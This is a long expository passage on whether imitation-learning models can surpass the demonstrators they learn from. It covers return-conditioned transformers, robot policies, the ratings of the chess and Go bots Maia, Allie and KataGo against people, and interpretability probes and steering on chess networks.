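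In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single decision transformer on 41 Atari video games. The training data came from programs that learned the games by reinforcement learning. It was recorded at 50 stages of each program's training, so it ranged from beginner to expert play. The network itself was trained only to predict the recorded returns, actions and rewards, without reinforcement learning.

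This network also chooses its own target. It predicts how likely each return is from the current situation, and then the program favours high ones by adding

10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

to the logarithm of each return's probability. If the returns run from −20 to 100, a return that is 12 points higher gets 2.7 times as much extra weight. Very unlikely returns remain unlikely. This largely avoids the problem that Maia-3 and Allie face when a user enters a rating that no player in the data had.

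The network scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 101% for the training data. It outperformed plain imitation of the same data in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also compared its three best attempts at each game with the highest score in the data, and the network did better in a number of games, but not all. Because this comparison uses peak scores and transcendence concerns averages, it only suggests that the network was better than its best demonstrator in those games.

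Lee and colleagues also trained smaller networks on only the best tenth of the recorded games. Plain imitation improved, as expected without the weak demonstrators. The return-conditioned network did better when trained on all the games than on the best tenth, and it also outperformed plain imitation of the best tenth. Bad play apparently contains useful information about a game if the network can distinguish it from good play.

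### When the high score was luck

Conditioning on the return can fail when chance affects the outcome. In a simplified version of an example from Paster and colleagues, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Suppose the demonstrators choose the two equally often. For every 100 safe actions that return 1, 50 gambles do too, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 would gamble a third of the time.

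A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average is

(1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) ≈ −0.17

The model could earn 1 every time by playing safe. More data doesn't help, because a third of the attempts that returned 1 would still be gambles. The model has correctly learned what people did when they got 1, but some of them got it by gambling, so copying them doesn't reliably earn 1.

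Low temperature would solve the problem here, since the safe action is the most common one among the successes. But if the demonstrators gambled three times as often as they played safe, low temperature would make the problem worse. Gambles would then make up 60% of the successes, so a greedy model would always gamble and average −2.5. Asking for a higher return can lower the average further. If another gamble returns 5 or −15 with equal probability, a model asked for 5 always takes it and averages −5.

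In chess, the opponent's mistakes have an effect similar to that of dice. An unsound sacrifice wins when the opponent misses the refutation, and a model conditioned on winning would learn from those games that the sacrifice is good. Conditioning on a rating is less vulnerable to this problem, because a rating summarizes many games and barely changes with the success or failure of one sacrifice.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, is similar in that respect. It first sorts the recorded attempts into groups, using an adversarial training step that pushes the groups to reflect what the player did and to contain no information about how chance turned out. ESPER then labels each attempt with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the example, all gambles would go into one group with a label of −2.5. Paster and colleagues also proved that a model of this type can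 reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the chance events.

The method was tested on the gambling task, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average in each is 1. The last column shows results for CQL, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from the same recordings.

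| Task | Conditioned on return | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

(Another passage in the paper gives the return-conditioned model only 0.2 in Connect Four.) In 2048, the data came from a random player and an expert program. ESPER could win between 30% and 80% of its games, depending on the request, and its learned labels matched the levels of those two players. It therefore seems to have recovered the expert's level of play without exceeding it. The return-conditioned model won at most about 60% of its games, and giving it 20 times as much data made no difference.

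Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games involve almost no chance, which hides this weakness. The good results of Lee and colleagues are therefore little evidence of how return conditioning would work in less predictable settings.

### Robots that learn which actions were good

Some recent robot policies use a label for each short stretch of behaviour instead of one for the whole attempt. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. The model, also called π∗0.6, controls a robot's arms using camera images and a written instruction.

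RECAP conditions on the advantage, which measures how much better things went after an action than one would have expected before it. A second network, the value function, looks at the images and estimates how many more steps the robot needs to finish, counted as a negative number, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 60. The advantage is

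−20 + (−60) − (−100) = 20

because the robot used 20 steps to make 40 steps' worth of progress. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the training example includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with these labels attached. In use, it always receives the positive label.

Amin and colleagues also give a formula for strengthening the effect of the label, where o is what the robot observes and I stands for the positive label:

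π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × (π(a | I, o) / π(a | o))^β

At β = 1 this formula gives the policy with the positive label, and higher values exaggerate the difference that the label makes. Suppose that three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 overall, but 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 among the actions with positive labels. At β = 2 the third action's probability rises to 0.64, because the formula favours actions that are more common among those with positive labels than they are overall. A temperature of 0.5, applied to the original probabilities, would cut it to 0.11, because a low temperature favours whatever demonstrators did most often. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can make a robot's movements too aggressive, and they mostly used β = 1.

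Calculating an advantage doesn't by itself remove luck. In the example with equally common safe actions and gambles, the average return is −0.75. A winning gamble and a safe action both return 1, which is 1.75 above average, so both would get a positive label if the calculation used the actual result. The value function averages over what may happen later, but not over lucky events during the behaviour that the label covers.

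RECAP uses more reinforcement learning than Decision Transformer does. After training on human demonstrations, the robot tries the task itself. People mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. RECAP then adds the new attempts to the training data and retrains both networks. Amin and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, while *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on robot training, describes the policy training as supervised learning that avoids policy gradients. Both descriptions are accurate, because the policy learns by labelled imitation, but the rewards and the robot's own attempts give it information that the human demonstrations lacked.

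Practice more than doubled the robot's successful completions per hour, both in folding varied laundry and in making espresso, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with training on demonstrations alone. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from an arrangement in which the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections, raised its success rate to 97%.

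These comparisons are with earlier policies. Amin and colleagues say they aim to exceed the speed and reliability of the people who operate the robots remotely, but they don't report a direct comparison with those people. It is therefore unclear whether π∗0.6 beat its best demonstrations.

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the label, because their robots don't practise. They trained policies to stack bowls and to hang a key on a hook. For each task they recorded 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with deliberate failed tries followed by recoveries. ALIGN labels a moment as positive if the scene appears to have progressed enough since 50 video frames earlier. It learns to estimate progress from the order of frames in the clean demonstrations, so nobody has to mark good and bad actions for training. The table gives success rates over 30 trials.

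| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, clean demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style label, given as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's label, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's label, fed into every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The messy demonstrations hardly changed the results of plain imitation, but they improved those of labelled imitation. With 30 trials, the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be luck, but some smaller gaps could be, such as the difference of five successes between the last two rows for key hanging.

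ALIGN also suggests that how a label enters the network can matter. Feeding the label into every layer of the part that produces movements worked better than adding it to the text instruction, at least for the bowls. Wang and colleagues found that the text label changed the predicted movements less consistently, and ChessGPT had a similar problem with ratings in its prompt. In Maia-3, however, it made little difference where Dziwniel and Lu added the clock time.

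ALIGN's policies did not surpass their demonstrators on this measure. They succeeded 90% and 57% of the time, while every demonstration in the training data ended in success. The comparison is demanding because the researchers left out failed demonstrations, but ALIGN still shows an improvement only over plain imitation.

### Working out who is skilled

Conditioning requires a rating, a score or some other sign of quality. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer demonstrators' expertise from data that record who took each action but not how good it was. Their six demonstrators control simulated bodies that walk, run or swim. Each draws an unknown share of its actions from a good policy and the rest from a poor one.

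The method, LEOS-IL, trains a network to predict which demonstrator an action came from. Suppose one demonstrator uses the good policy 90% of the time, another uses it 10% of the time, and both supply the same amount of data. An action that only the good policy would take then has a 90% chance of coming from the first demonstrator. If these percentages of good-policy use were known, the network's predictions could be converted into a score for each action.

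The demonstrators' shares are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random values and uses them to score the actions. The fraction of each demonstrator's actions that score above one half becomes the new estimate of that demonstrator's share, and the process repeats. If all the demonstrators end up with similar estimates, it restarts. Nothing in the data shows which of the two policies is the good one, so an expert has to judge a few actions (Pan and colleagues used five, though one worked about as well). The method needs no other quality labels.

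LEOS-IL then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy in the simulator, with the inferred scores as the reward. In the hardest test, the demonstrators took only 5–15% of their actions from the good policy. On Ant, a task with a four-legged body, the new policy scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behaviour cloning. The datasets' average scores imply that the good policy scores about 6,800 and the poor one about 1,300. If each demonstrator's score is the corresponding weighted average of the two, the best of the six would score about 2,100. The new policy scored far above that estimate but below the good policy that supplied the best actions.

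In an easier test, the shares ranged from 10% to 90%. LEOS-IL scored 6,085, and the best demonstrator would score about 6,200 by the same estimate. The method greatly outperformed a uniformly weak group but only roughly matched the best demonstrator in a mixed group.

Voting could not have produced the result in the hardest test, because about 90% of the actions came from the same poor policy. The demonstrators therefore shared the same errors, and the most common action would usually be a bad one. LEOS-IL could find the less common good actions because some demonstrators took them more often than others did. An earlier method, ILEED, also infers expertise but assumes that unskilled demonstrators act at random. It scored 1,377 on the same data, slightly less than behaviour cloning.

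Training in the simulator alone doesn't explain the gain either. GAIL, a method that also trains there but treats every demonstration as equally good, scored 1,440. When Pan and colleagues gave GAIL only the good actions, it scored 5,542.

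## How strong imitation bots are against human opponents

ChessFormer's rating comes from games against Stockfish, but other imitation models have played thousands of games against people. In those games, bots trained to imitate weak players tend to be stronger than the players they imitate if they always choose the move they predict is most likely. Bots trained on strong players' games tend to be weaker than those players unless they also search.

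### The Maia bots on Lichess

Three of the nine original Maia networks play on Lichess as maia1, maia5 and maia9. They learned from games between players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s, respectively. Each bot plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without searching ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg advise anyone running the networks to limit the engine to the current position, and note that the networks then play the same move every time a position recurs. The Lichess bots therefore use opening books, which are prepared sets of first moves.

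Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (2020) that each Maia network plays better than the players in its training games. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out, but added that Maia 1100 still makes many human-like blunders.

By 2024 this was no longer true of all three bots. The table gives the ratings Lichess displayed in late May and June of that year, where available.

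| Bot | Ratings in its training games | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1520–1588 | 1432–1459 | 1513–1530 | 1576–1582 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1657 | – | 1662 | – |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | – | 1644 | – | – |

The blitz rating of maia1 was 1459 on its profile page, Lichess' *Maia Chess 1100*, about 300 points above the middle of its training band. The ratings on Lichess' *Maia Chess 1500* put maia5 about 110 points above the middle of its own band. But maia9's blitz rating on Lichess was about 300 points below those of the players it learned from, and it was still only 1686 in April 2026.

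In blitz, maia9 was only 185 points stronger than maia1, which gives it an expected score of 74% against maia1. The players they imitate are 800 points apart, which corresponds to an expected score of 99% for the stronger player. Jacob, Wu and colleagues had already noticed this smaller gap between the bots in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), where they found that maia9 was clearly weaker than the players it imitates at every speed except bullet, the fastest.

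Maia 1900 chooses its moves in the same way at every speed, but in bullet its human opponents have almost no time to calculate. The Maia team had left bullet games out of its training data because, as Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* explains, people play worse moves at that speed to avoid running out of time. Maia 1900 therefore learned from less hurried play than it faces in bullet.

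Comparing one bot's ratings across speeds is less useful, because each speed has its own rating pool. Classical games give people the longest to think, yet maia1's classical rating is one of its highest, so opponents' thinking time can't be the only factor. Ratings also drift. On Lichess, maia1's bullet rating rose from 1520 in late May 2024 to 1588 at the start of June, although the network was the same. A difference of 50 points between bots therefore means little, but a difference of 300 is too large to be drift.

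Bots also don't tire as people do. By June 2024, maia1 had logged 8,332 days of playing time since joining in February 2020, an average of more than five games at once, day and night. Endurance should raise the ratings of all three bots, so it can't explain why maia9 fell short.

Part of the shortfall could be explained by which players choose to challenge the bots. Someone who finds a winning line against a bot that always plays its top-ranked move can repeat it until the bot's opening book leads elsewhere, and strong players may be better at finding such lines. A bot that samples its moves is harder to exploit this way.

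### Allie's games with people

The basic version of Allie is such a bot. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from ChessFormer's), ran Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess for some weeks and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Every version of Allie except the greedy one took the opponent's rating as its own rating input, which should have made it an even match for everyone. Maia used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating.

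To measure how evenly matched the bots were, the researchers sorted the games into groups by the human player's rating, each 200 points wide. The skill calibration error of a group B is

SCE(B) = | bot's performance rating in B − average rating of the people in B |

A performance rating is the opponents' average rating plus the rating difference that FIDE's table lists for the score. A bot that scores 75% against players who average 2000 has a performance rating of 2193, and its error is 193 points.

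| Version | How it chose moves | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nearest of nine networks | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled | Temperature 1 | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | Top move, rating input fixed at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
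| Allie, adaptive search | 50 simulations on average | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The sampled version was only 34 points too strong for 1100-rated players, close to what Proposition 1 would predict for a faithful copy. It remained a fair match for players rated up to about 2100, but scored just 11.1% against those above 2400. One opponent rated 2038 complained that it had sacrificed a piece for nothing. This is a natural failing of a model that copies the first move of a strong player's sacrifice but can't find the later moves that justify it.

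Greedy Allie has large errors by design, because its rating input was 2500 even when it played beginners. Its performance of 1799 against 1100-rated players implies a score of about 98%, so a few more losses would have changed the figure a lot. The comparison at 2500 is more useful because the sampled and greedy versions had similar rating inputs. Greedy play added 124 points but still left the bot 240 points short of that level. By contrast, low temperature raised ChessFormer 1000 about 500 points above its rating cap.

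If the games were spread evenly over the five bots and eight rating groups, each result would be based on about 190 games and be uncertain by about 50 points either way. The strongest group probably had fewer games, since 99.6% of players on the site are rated below 2500. Chance could explain much of the gap between average errors of 49 and 80, but not the gap between 2136 and 2528.

Maia's games in the study were closer than its Lichess ratings would predict, against both strong and weak opponents. Against 2500-rated players, it used the same network as maia9, but its performance rating was about 450 to 500 points above maia9's blitz ratings. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1686 should score about 1% against 2500-rated opponents, but Maia scored 12.5% against players above 2400. Against weak opponents, its performance rating was 1251, below maia1's blitz rating of around 1450.

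If Maia sampled its moves in the study, that would help explain its weaker results against beginners. A performance rating is unreliable when it is far from the opponents' own ratings, so the bots without search may be even further below 2500 than the table suggests. Adaptive search's result against the strongest players is more reliable because its score was close to 50%, and an even score means equal strength in those games under any rating formula. This still assumes that people tried as hard as they normally do. All of them knew they were playing a bot, and strong players may take a bot less seriously than a human opponent.

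### A Go network with a rank setting

The same pattern appears in Go. Amateur ranks in Go run from about 20 kyu up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2024 its developers released a separate network that predicts human moves, described in KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*. The user can set it to imitate amateurs of a chosen rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan, or professionals of a chosen year from 1800 onwards.

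According to the release notes, the network's predictions are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (calculation, in Go terms), and will be less accurate at high dan ranks. A later release, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, includes 9-dan settings with search that may be mildly superhuman. That strength comes only partly from imitation, because KataGo uses the human network alongside its usual self-trained one.

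Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested whether the rank settings match the network's real strength. They report that KataGo's guide recommends sampling moves according to the network's probabilities. They tested both this method and greedy play against programs of roughly known rank, with 200 games per pairing.

| Rank setting | Opponent | Wins with greedy play | Wins with sampling |
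|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi, set to 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi, set to 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

By the Elo formula, switching from sampling to greedy play adds roughly 430 to 750 points. Hsueh and Ikeda attribute the gain to majority voting, as the Maia team did. But the network also learned from players far above 2 dan, so its greedy strength at that setting may partly come from their games. The Maia networks give clearer evidence because each learned from a single rating band.

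In a further test with 100 games per pairing, Hsueh and Ikeda used bots with an added correction that favoured moves near the opponent's last one. These bots were an even match at temperatures between the two extremes. A temperature of about 0.83 gave win rates of 51% at 8 kyu and 48% at 2 dan, while the best value at 3 kyu was about 0.95. A user who wants an opponent of a particular rank therefore has to adjust the temperature as well as the rank, and Hsueh and Ikeda found no rule for choosing the temperature.

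If the network were a perfect copy, sampling should have given even results. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that it copies imperfectly, and that one terrible move can lose the game. Terrible moves alone don't explain the deficit, because people of the same rank also make them. But small flaws in the copy can add up in a game as long as Go. If 1% of the network's probability at each turn went to moves that no player of that rank would consider, it would play at least one of them in about 70% of games in which it makes 120 moves. The programs' ranks are also approximate, so part of the deficit could come from a mismatch with the network's scale.

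People, especially weak players, tend to reply close to the opponent's last move. The network does this much less, which is one clear flaw. Correcting for distance raised its move-matching accuracy from 40.0% to 46.8% at 16 kyu, but only from 56.3% to 57.8% at 9 dan. The correction made little difference to the win rates with sampling, so this flaw is probably not why the sampled bot is weak.

Players' reports that the network is weaker than its nominal rank are only anecdotes. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a fairly new player who claimed a rank of about 20 to 18 kyu reported regularly beating the network at settings as strong as 10 kyu. Another participant thought the player's moves looked better than 20 kyu. A third guessed that the network had learned from too few games by weak players. The reports fit the sampling results, but the players may have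 used unusual settings or misjudged their own rank.

Bots trained on the games of strong Go players also fell short of those players' level. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier Go networks that learned from top experts and masters but reached only a middling expert level without search. According to a post in the release thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, bots trained on amateur or professional games reached 4 or 5 dan on a Go server without search.

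### Shared mistakes and missing calculation

Averaging explains the first half of the pattern well, but it doesn't remove mistakes that weak players share, which may be why maia1's rating stops at around 1500. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6. The networks predict that players stop choosing it only at a rating of around 1500, so a greedy bot trained on weaker players would play it every time.

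Maia also predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of even the worst blunders, such as leaving the queen to be taken. The University of Toronto CSSLab, where part of the Maia team works, argues that this would be impossible if weak players played good moves mixed with random errors. It concludes that an "1100-rated style" exists. This limits the committee explanation, because players with the same style will often agree on the same mistake.

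Strong players make fewer errors that a vote could correct, and more of their advantage comes from calculation. Suppose a game contains five positions in which only a long calculation reveals the right move. A strong player who finds each move 90% of the time will find all five in 59% of games. If a network that can't do the calculation gives each of these moves a probability of 0.6, a bot that samples from it will find all five in only 8% of games. Greedy play would avoid these errors only where the right move is still the most probable one.

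If calculation is what's missing, adding a little search to the same network should help most at high ratings. Jacob and colleagues tested this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each step, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c p(a | s) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is the average result found so far after move a, p is the imitation model's probability for that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried each move. The constant c determines how closely the search follows p. The bot then chooses a move with probability proportional to N.

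In the earlier trap, 55% of players blunder and 45% find the best move. If the search estimates the blunder's value at 0.2 and the best move's at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after 50 trials the blunder's share falls from 55% to about 40% when c is 5, and to about 15% when c is 1. Lowering the temperature would have increased the blunder's share. Search can correct a shared mistake because a network that doesn't detect a trap in advance may still evaluate the position as lost a few moves later.

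In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, searching with 50 trials per move made the Maia networks stronger and better at predicting human moves. At its best setting, search raised prediction accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for Maia 1100, 0.5 for Maia 1500 and 1.1 for Maia 1900. The original Maia team had found that search reduced accuracy, but they had not kept their search as close to the human probabilities. Some versions of Maia 1900 with search won more than 90% of their games against the same network without it, and still predicted human moves better.

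Search helped even more when a network had to predict players stronger than those it learned from. The difference between weaker and stronger players' moves therefore resembles the difference that a little calculation makes. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the combination of search and a network against people, but Allie's developers later did.

Allie's adaptive search sets the number of simulations in proportion to how long the network expects a person to think. If the average prediction were 3 seconds, a move predicted to take half a second would get about 8 simulations, and one predicted to take 12 seconds would get 200. With the same total computation, adaptive search performed 210 points better than fixed search against 2500-rated players. A strong player apparently gains much of the benefit of calculation in a few difficult positions, and the network had learned from human games which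 positions are likely to be difficult.

Either kind of search raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, although play at the highest level was almost 400 rating points stronger with adaptive search.

A single pass through a network can still reach high ratings, as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network did after learning from Stockfish's evaluations. Allie's developers concluded that their model was limited mainly by its data, because doubling the size of the network improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, while halving the training data lowered it by 1.0 point.

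The rating above which a bot is weaker than the players it imitates also depends on the network. For the Maia bots, it is somewhere between 1550 and 1950. Allie, a much larger network that takes the game's earlier moves as input, matched those players up to about 2100 even without greedy play.

Allie with adaptive search learned only from human games and was an even match for 2500-rated players, but it isn't a pure imitation model. Its network learned to predict both people's moves and who would win, and the search uses the win predictions to favour winning moves. Its developers built that preference into the search program, so the bot's strength doesn't show that the network learned a similar process through imitation.

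## What probes and interventions find inside the networks

Researchers can't tell from a network's playing strength how it chooses its moves, so they study its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer between the input and the move. They mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the activations, such as whether a knight is under attack. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Showing that takes an intervention, in which researchers change the activations while the network runs and measure the effect on its moves.

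### A board and a skill estimate in Chess-GPT

Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT, which receives only the text of a game, represents where the pieces are on the board. For each square, a linear probe multiplies a layer's 512 activations by a matrix of learned weights to get a probability for each of 13 possibilities (an empty square or one of the 12 kinds of piece). In 10,000 games from outside the training data, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network with random weights reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original pieces.

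Karvonen then edited this internal board in 5,000 positions without changing the text of the game. Each edit removed a piece that the network was about to move, by subtracting the activation pattern that the probe associates with that piece on that square. If the network relies on its internal board, it should now choose moves that would be legal without the piece. The share of such moves rose from 41% to 92%, so the network does use the board that the probes detect. However, the edits also blurred the positions of other pieces.

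Chess-GPT also estimates how strong the players are, although its training text contained no ratings. Karvonen trained probes on the network's activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Such an estimate helps predict the next move, because weak and strong players choose different moves.

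To find out whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen calculated a skill vector. This is the average of the activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. The intervention adds a multiple of the vector to a layer's activations:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original list of activations, v is the skill vector and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α moves the activations towards those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α towards those typical of weak players' games. In the 16-layer network, adding one tenth of the vector in layers 11 to 15 strengthened play the most. Large values of α produce illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept the change small enough that more than 98% of moves remained legal.

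The table shows the networks' scores against Stockfish level 0 over 5,000 games per setting. Half of the tests began from positions reached by 20 random moves.

| Network | Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
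| 8 layers | After 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, adding the vector to the larger network raised its strength by only about 23 points from the normal start, but by about 230 points after random moves. Karvonen argues that random moves look like weak play, so the network continues the game as weak players would. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Unfamiliar positions can't be the only reason for the poor results, because the vector recovered much of the lost strength without containing any information about the position.

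Subtracting the vector lowered the larger network's performance by about 490 points in games from the normal starting position. This result is harder to interpret, because the vector may reflect other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as their choice of openings, and pushing a network away from its usual activations could by itself damage its play.

ChessFormer is a similar network, so it probably estimates skill too. After a well-played opening, this would let it favour the moves of the stronger players it learned from.

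### What Maia-2 retains at weak settings

Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can change the rating while keeping the board and the network the same. Jiao and colleagues asked whether a low rating setting removes chess knowledge from Maia-2's activations or changes how the network uses that knowledge.

They ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, giving both players the same rating each time. They kept the positions where, as the rating rose, Maia-2's top move changed from an inferior move to Stockfish's best move and never changed back. They also required the move at the lowest setting to be a blunder, meaning it reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions met these conditions.

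The researchers then defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the current board. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, pins and king danger, meaning that the opponent attacks at least five squares next to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move failed to deal with.

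Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating setting. Each concept was present in half of the test positions, so guessing would have been right half the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which typically varied by less than a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. So Maia-2's activations contain these concepts in nearly the same form at every rating.

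Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its early layers process the board before the rating enters, and the later layers add to the early layers' output without replacing it. Information about a fork could therefore pass through the network without affecting the move. A fork also depends only on where the pieces stand, so a probe may detect it from other information in the activations. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses the concept, at either low or high ratings.

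The researchers therefore tested whether the activations at low settings could support better moves. They retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for every move and has 8.2% of the network's parameters. They used the best moves that Maia-2 already played at its highest setting as the correct answers. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, then tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

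In another test, the researchers left the network's parameters unchanged and strengthened some of its internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Individual entries often correspond to recognizable patterns. The researchers selected up to 20 entries associated with the relevant concept and multiplied them by between 2 and 20. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move.

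| Rating setting | Original network | Features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The figures for the original network partly reflect how the researchers chose the positions, since they kept only those that Maia-2 got wrong at its lowest setting and right at its highest. The first row is above zero because it combines the settings for players below 1100 and for players rated 1100 to 1199. Maia-2 would do better at low settings on ordinary positions, so the interventions would have less to correct.

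Even so, retraining cut the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0% at settings where the original network had not yet found the best move. When Jiao and colleagues trained the new output layers only on activations from the highest setting, the layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time at settings below 1200. The activations at low and high settings must therefore be similar enough for one linear layer to find good moves in both.

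But the retrained layers had help that a player doesn't get, because the researchers had sorted the positions so that each layer was trained only on those where the best move addressed its own concept. If that concept is an attacked piece on e4, the layer can learn that moving or defending that piece is usually best. Choosing which of a position's many features matters may be exactly what the network fails to do at a low rating.

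Tests on positions involving other concepts support this interpretation. Each new layer did worse on these positions, on average, than the original network at every setting from 1200 upwards, so installing one in Maia-2 would not make it a stronger player. The activations at a low setting contain enough information to find most of the best moves, provided that someone has already identified the important concept.

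Strengthening features gives somewhat better evidence about how the original network works, because it doesn't change the output layer. Strengthening randomly chosen features raised accuracy at ratings below 1200 only to 16.3%, so the gain to 42.7% depends on using features associated with the concept. Maia-2 can evidently use some of the information in these features to choose better moves when they have more influence on later calculations. But here too the researchers chose the concept, and they tuned the strength of the change for each concept and rating.

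Neither intervention shows that Maia-2 surpasses the players it learned from. Its training data included games by players rated above 2000 as well as beginners, and the training targets in the study were moves it already played at its highest rating setting. The study shows that the network can retain what it learned from strong players even when a low setting makes it play weakly. Jiao and colleagues also note that their evidence doesn't rule out other effects of the rating input, and that the concepts they studied don't cover plans lasting several moves.

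### Deeper layers at higher ratings in Maia-3

A rating input could also change where in the network the calculation happens. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested this on a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares.

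Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the network's score for a particular move changed. The average depth of the heads' contribution is then

C = Σ ℓ m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ)

where ℓ is the layer number and m(ℓ) is the total size of the changes from switching off the heads in that layer. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4, or 3. If the total for layer 6 rises to 3, the average becomes 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

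Litman collected 500 positions in which a pawn could fork the king and queen, attacking both at once, and 500 each for knights, bishops and rooks. Litman repeated the measurements at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. In positions where the fork was the network's top move at every setting, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth by 0.52 layers for pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. The depth increased with every 100-point step, but between half and three quarters of the total increase came between 700 and 1200.

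The shift also occurred for bad moves. In the same positions, Litman measured the network's most probable move among those that left a piece to be taken for free. As the rating rose, these blunders became less probable, but the calculation behind their scores still moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Moves that made no threats showed the same trend. A higher rating therefore changes how the network scores moves in general, including those it makes less probable.

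Litman found that the last layers contribute more at high ratings than at low ones. This counts against a simple version of the idea that the network first finds a strong move and then adds a weak player's mistakes, since one might expect layers that add mistakes to contribute more at low ratings. But an average over many heads can't rule the idea out, because a small late change might be enough to turn a good move into a bad one.

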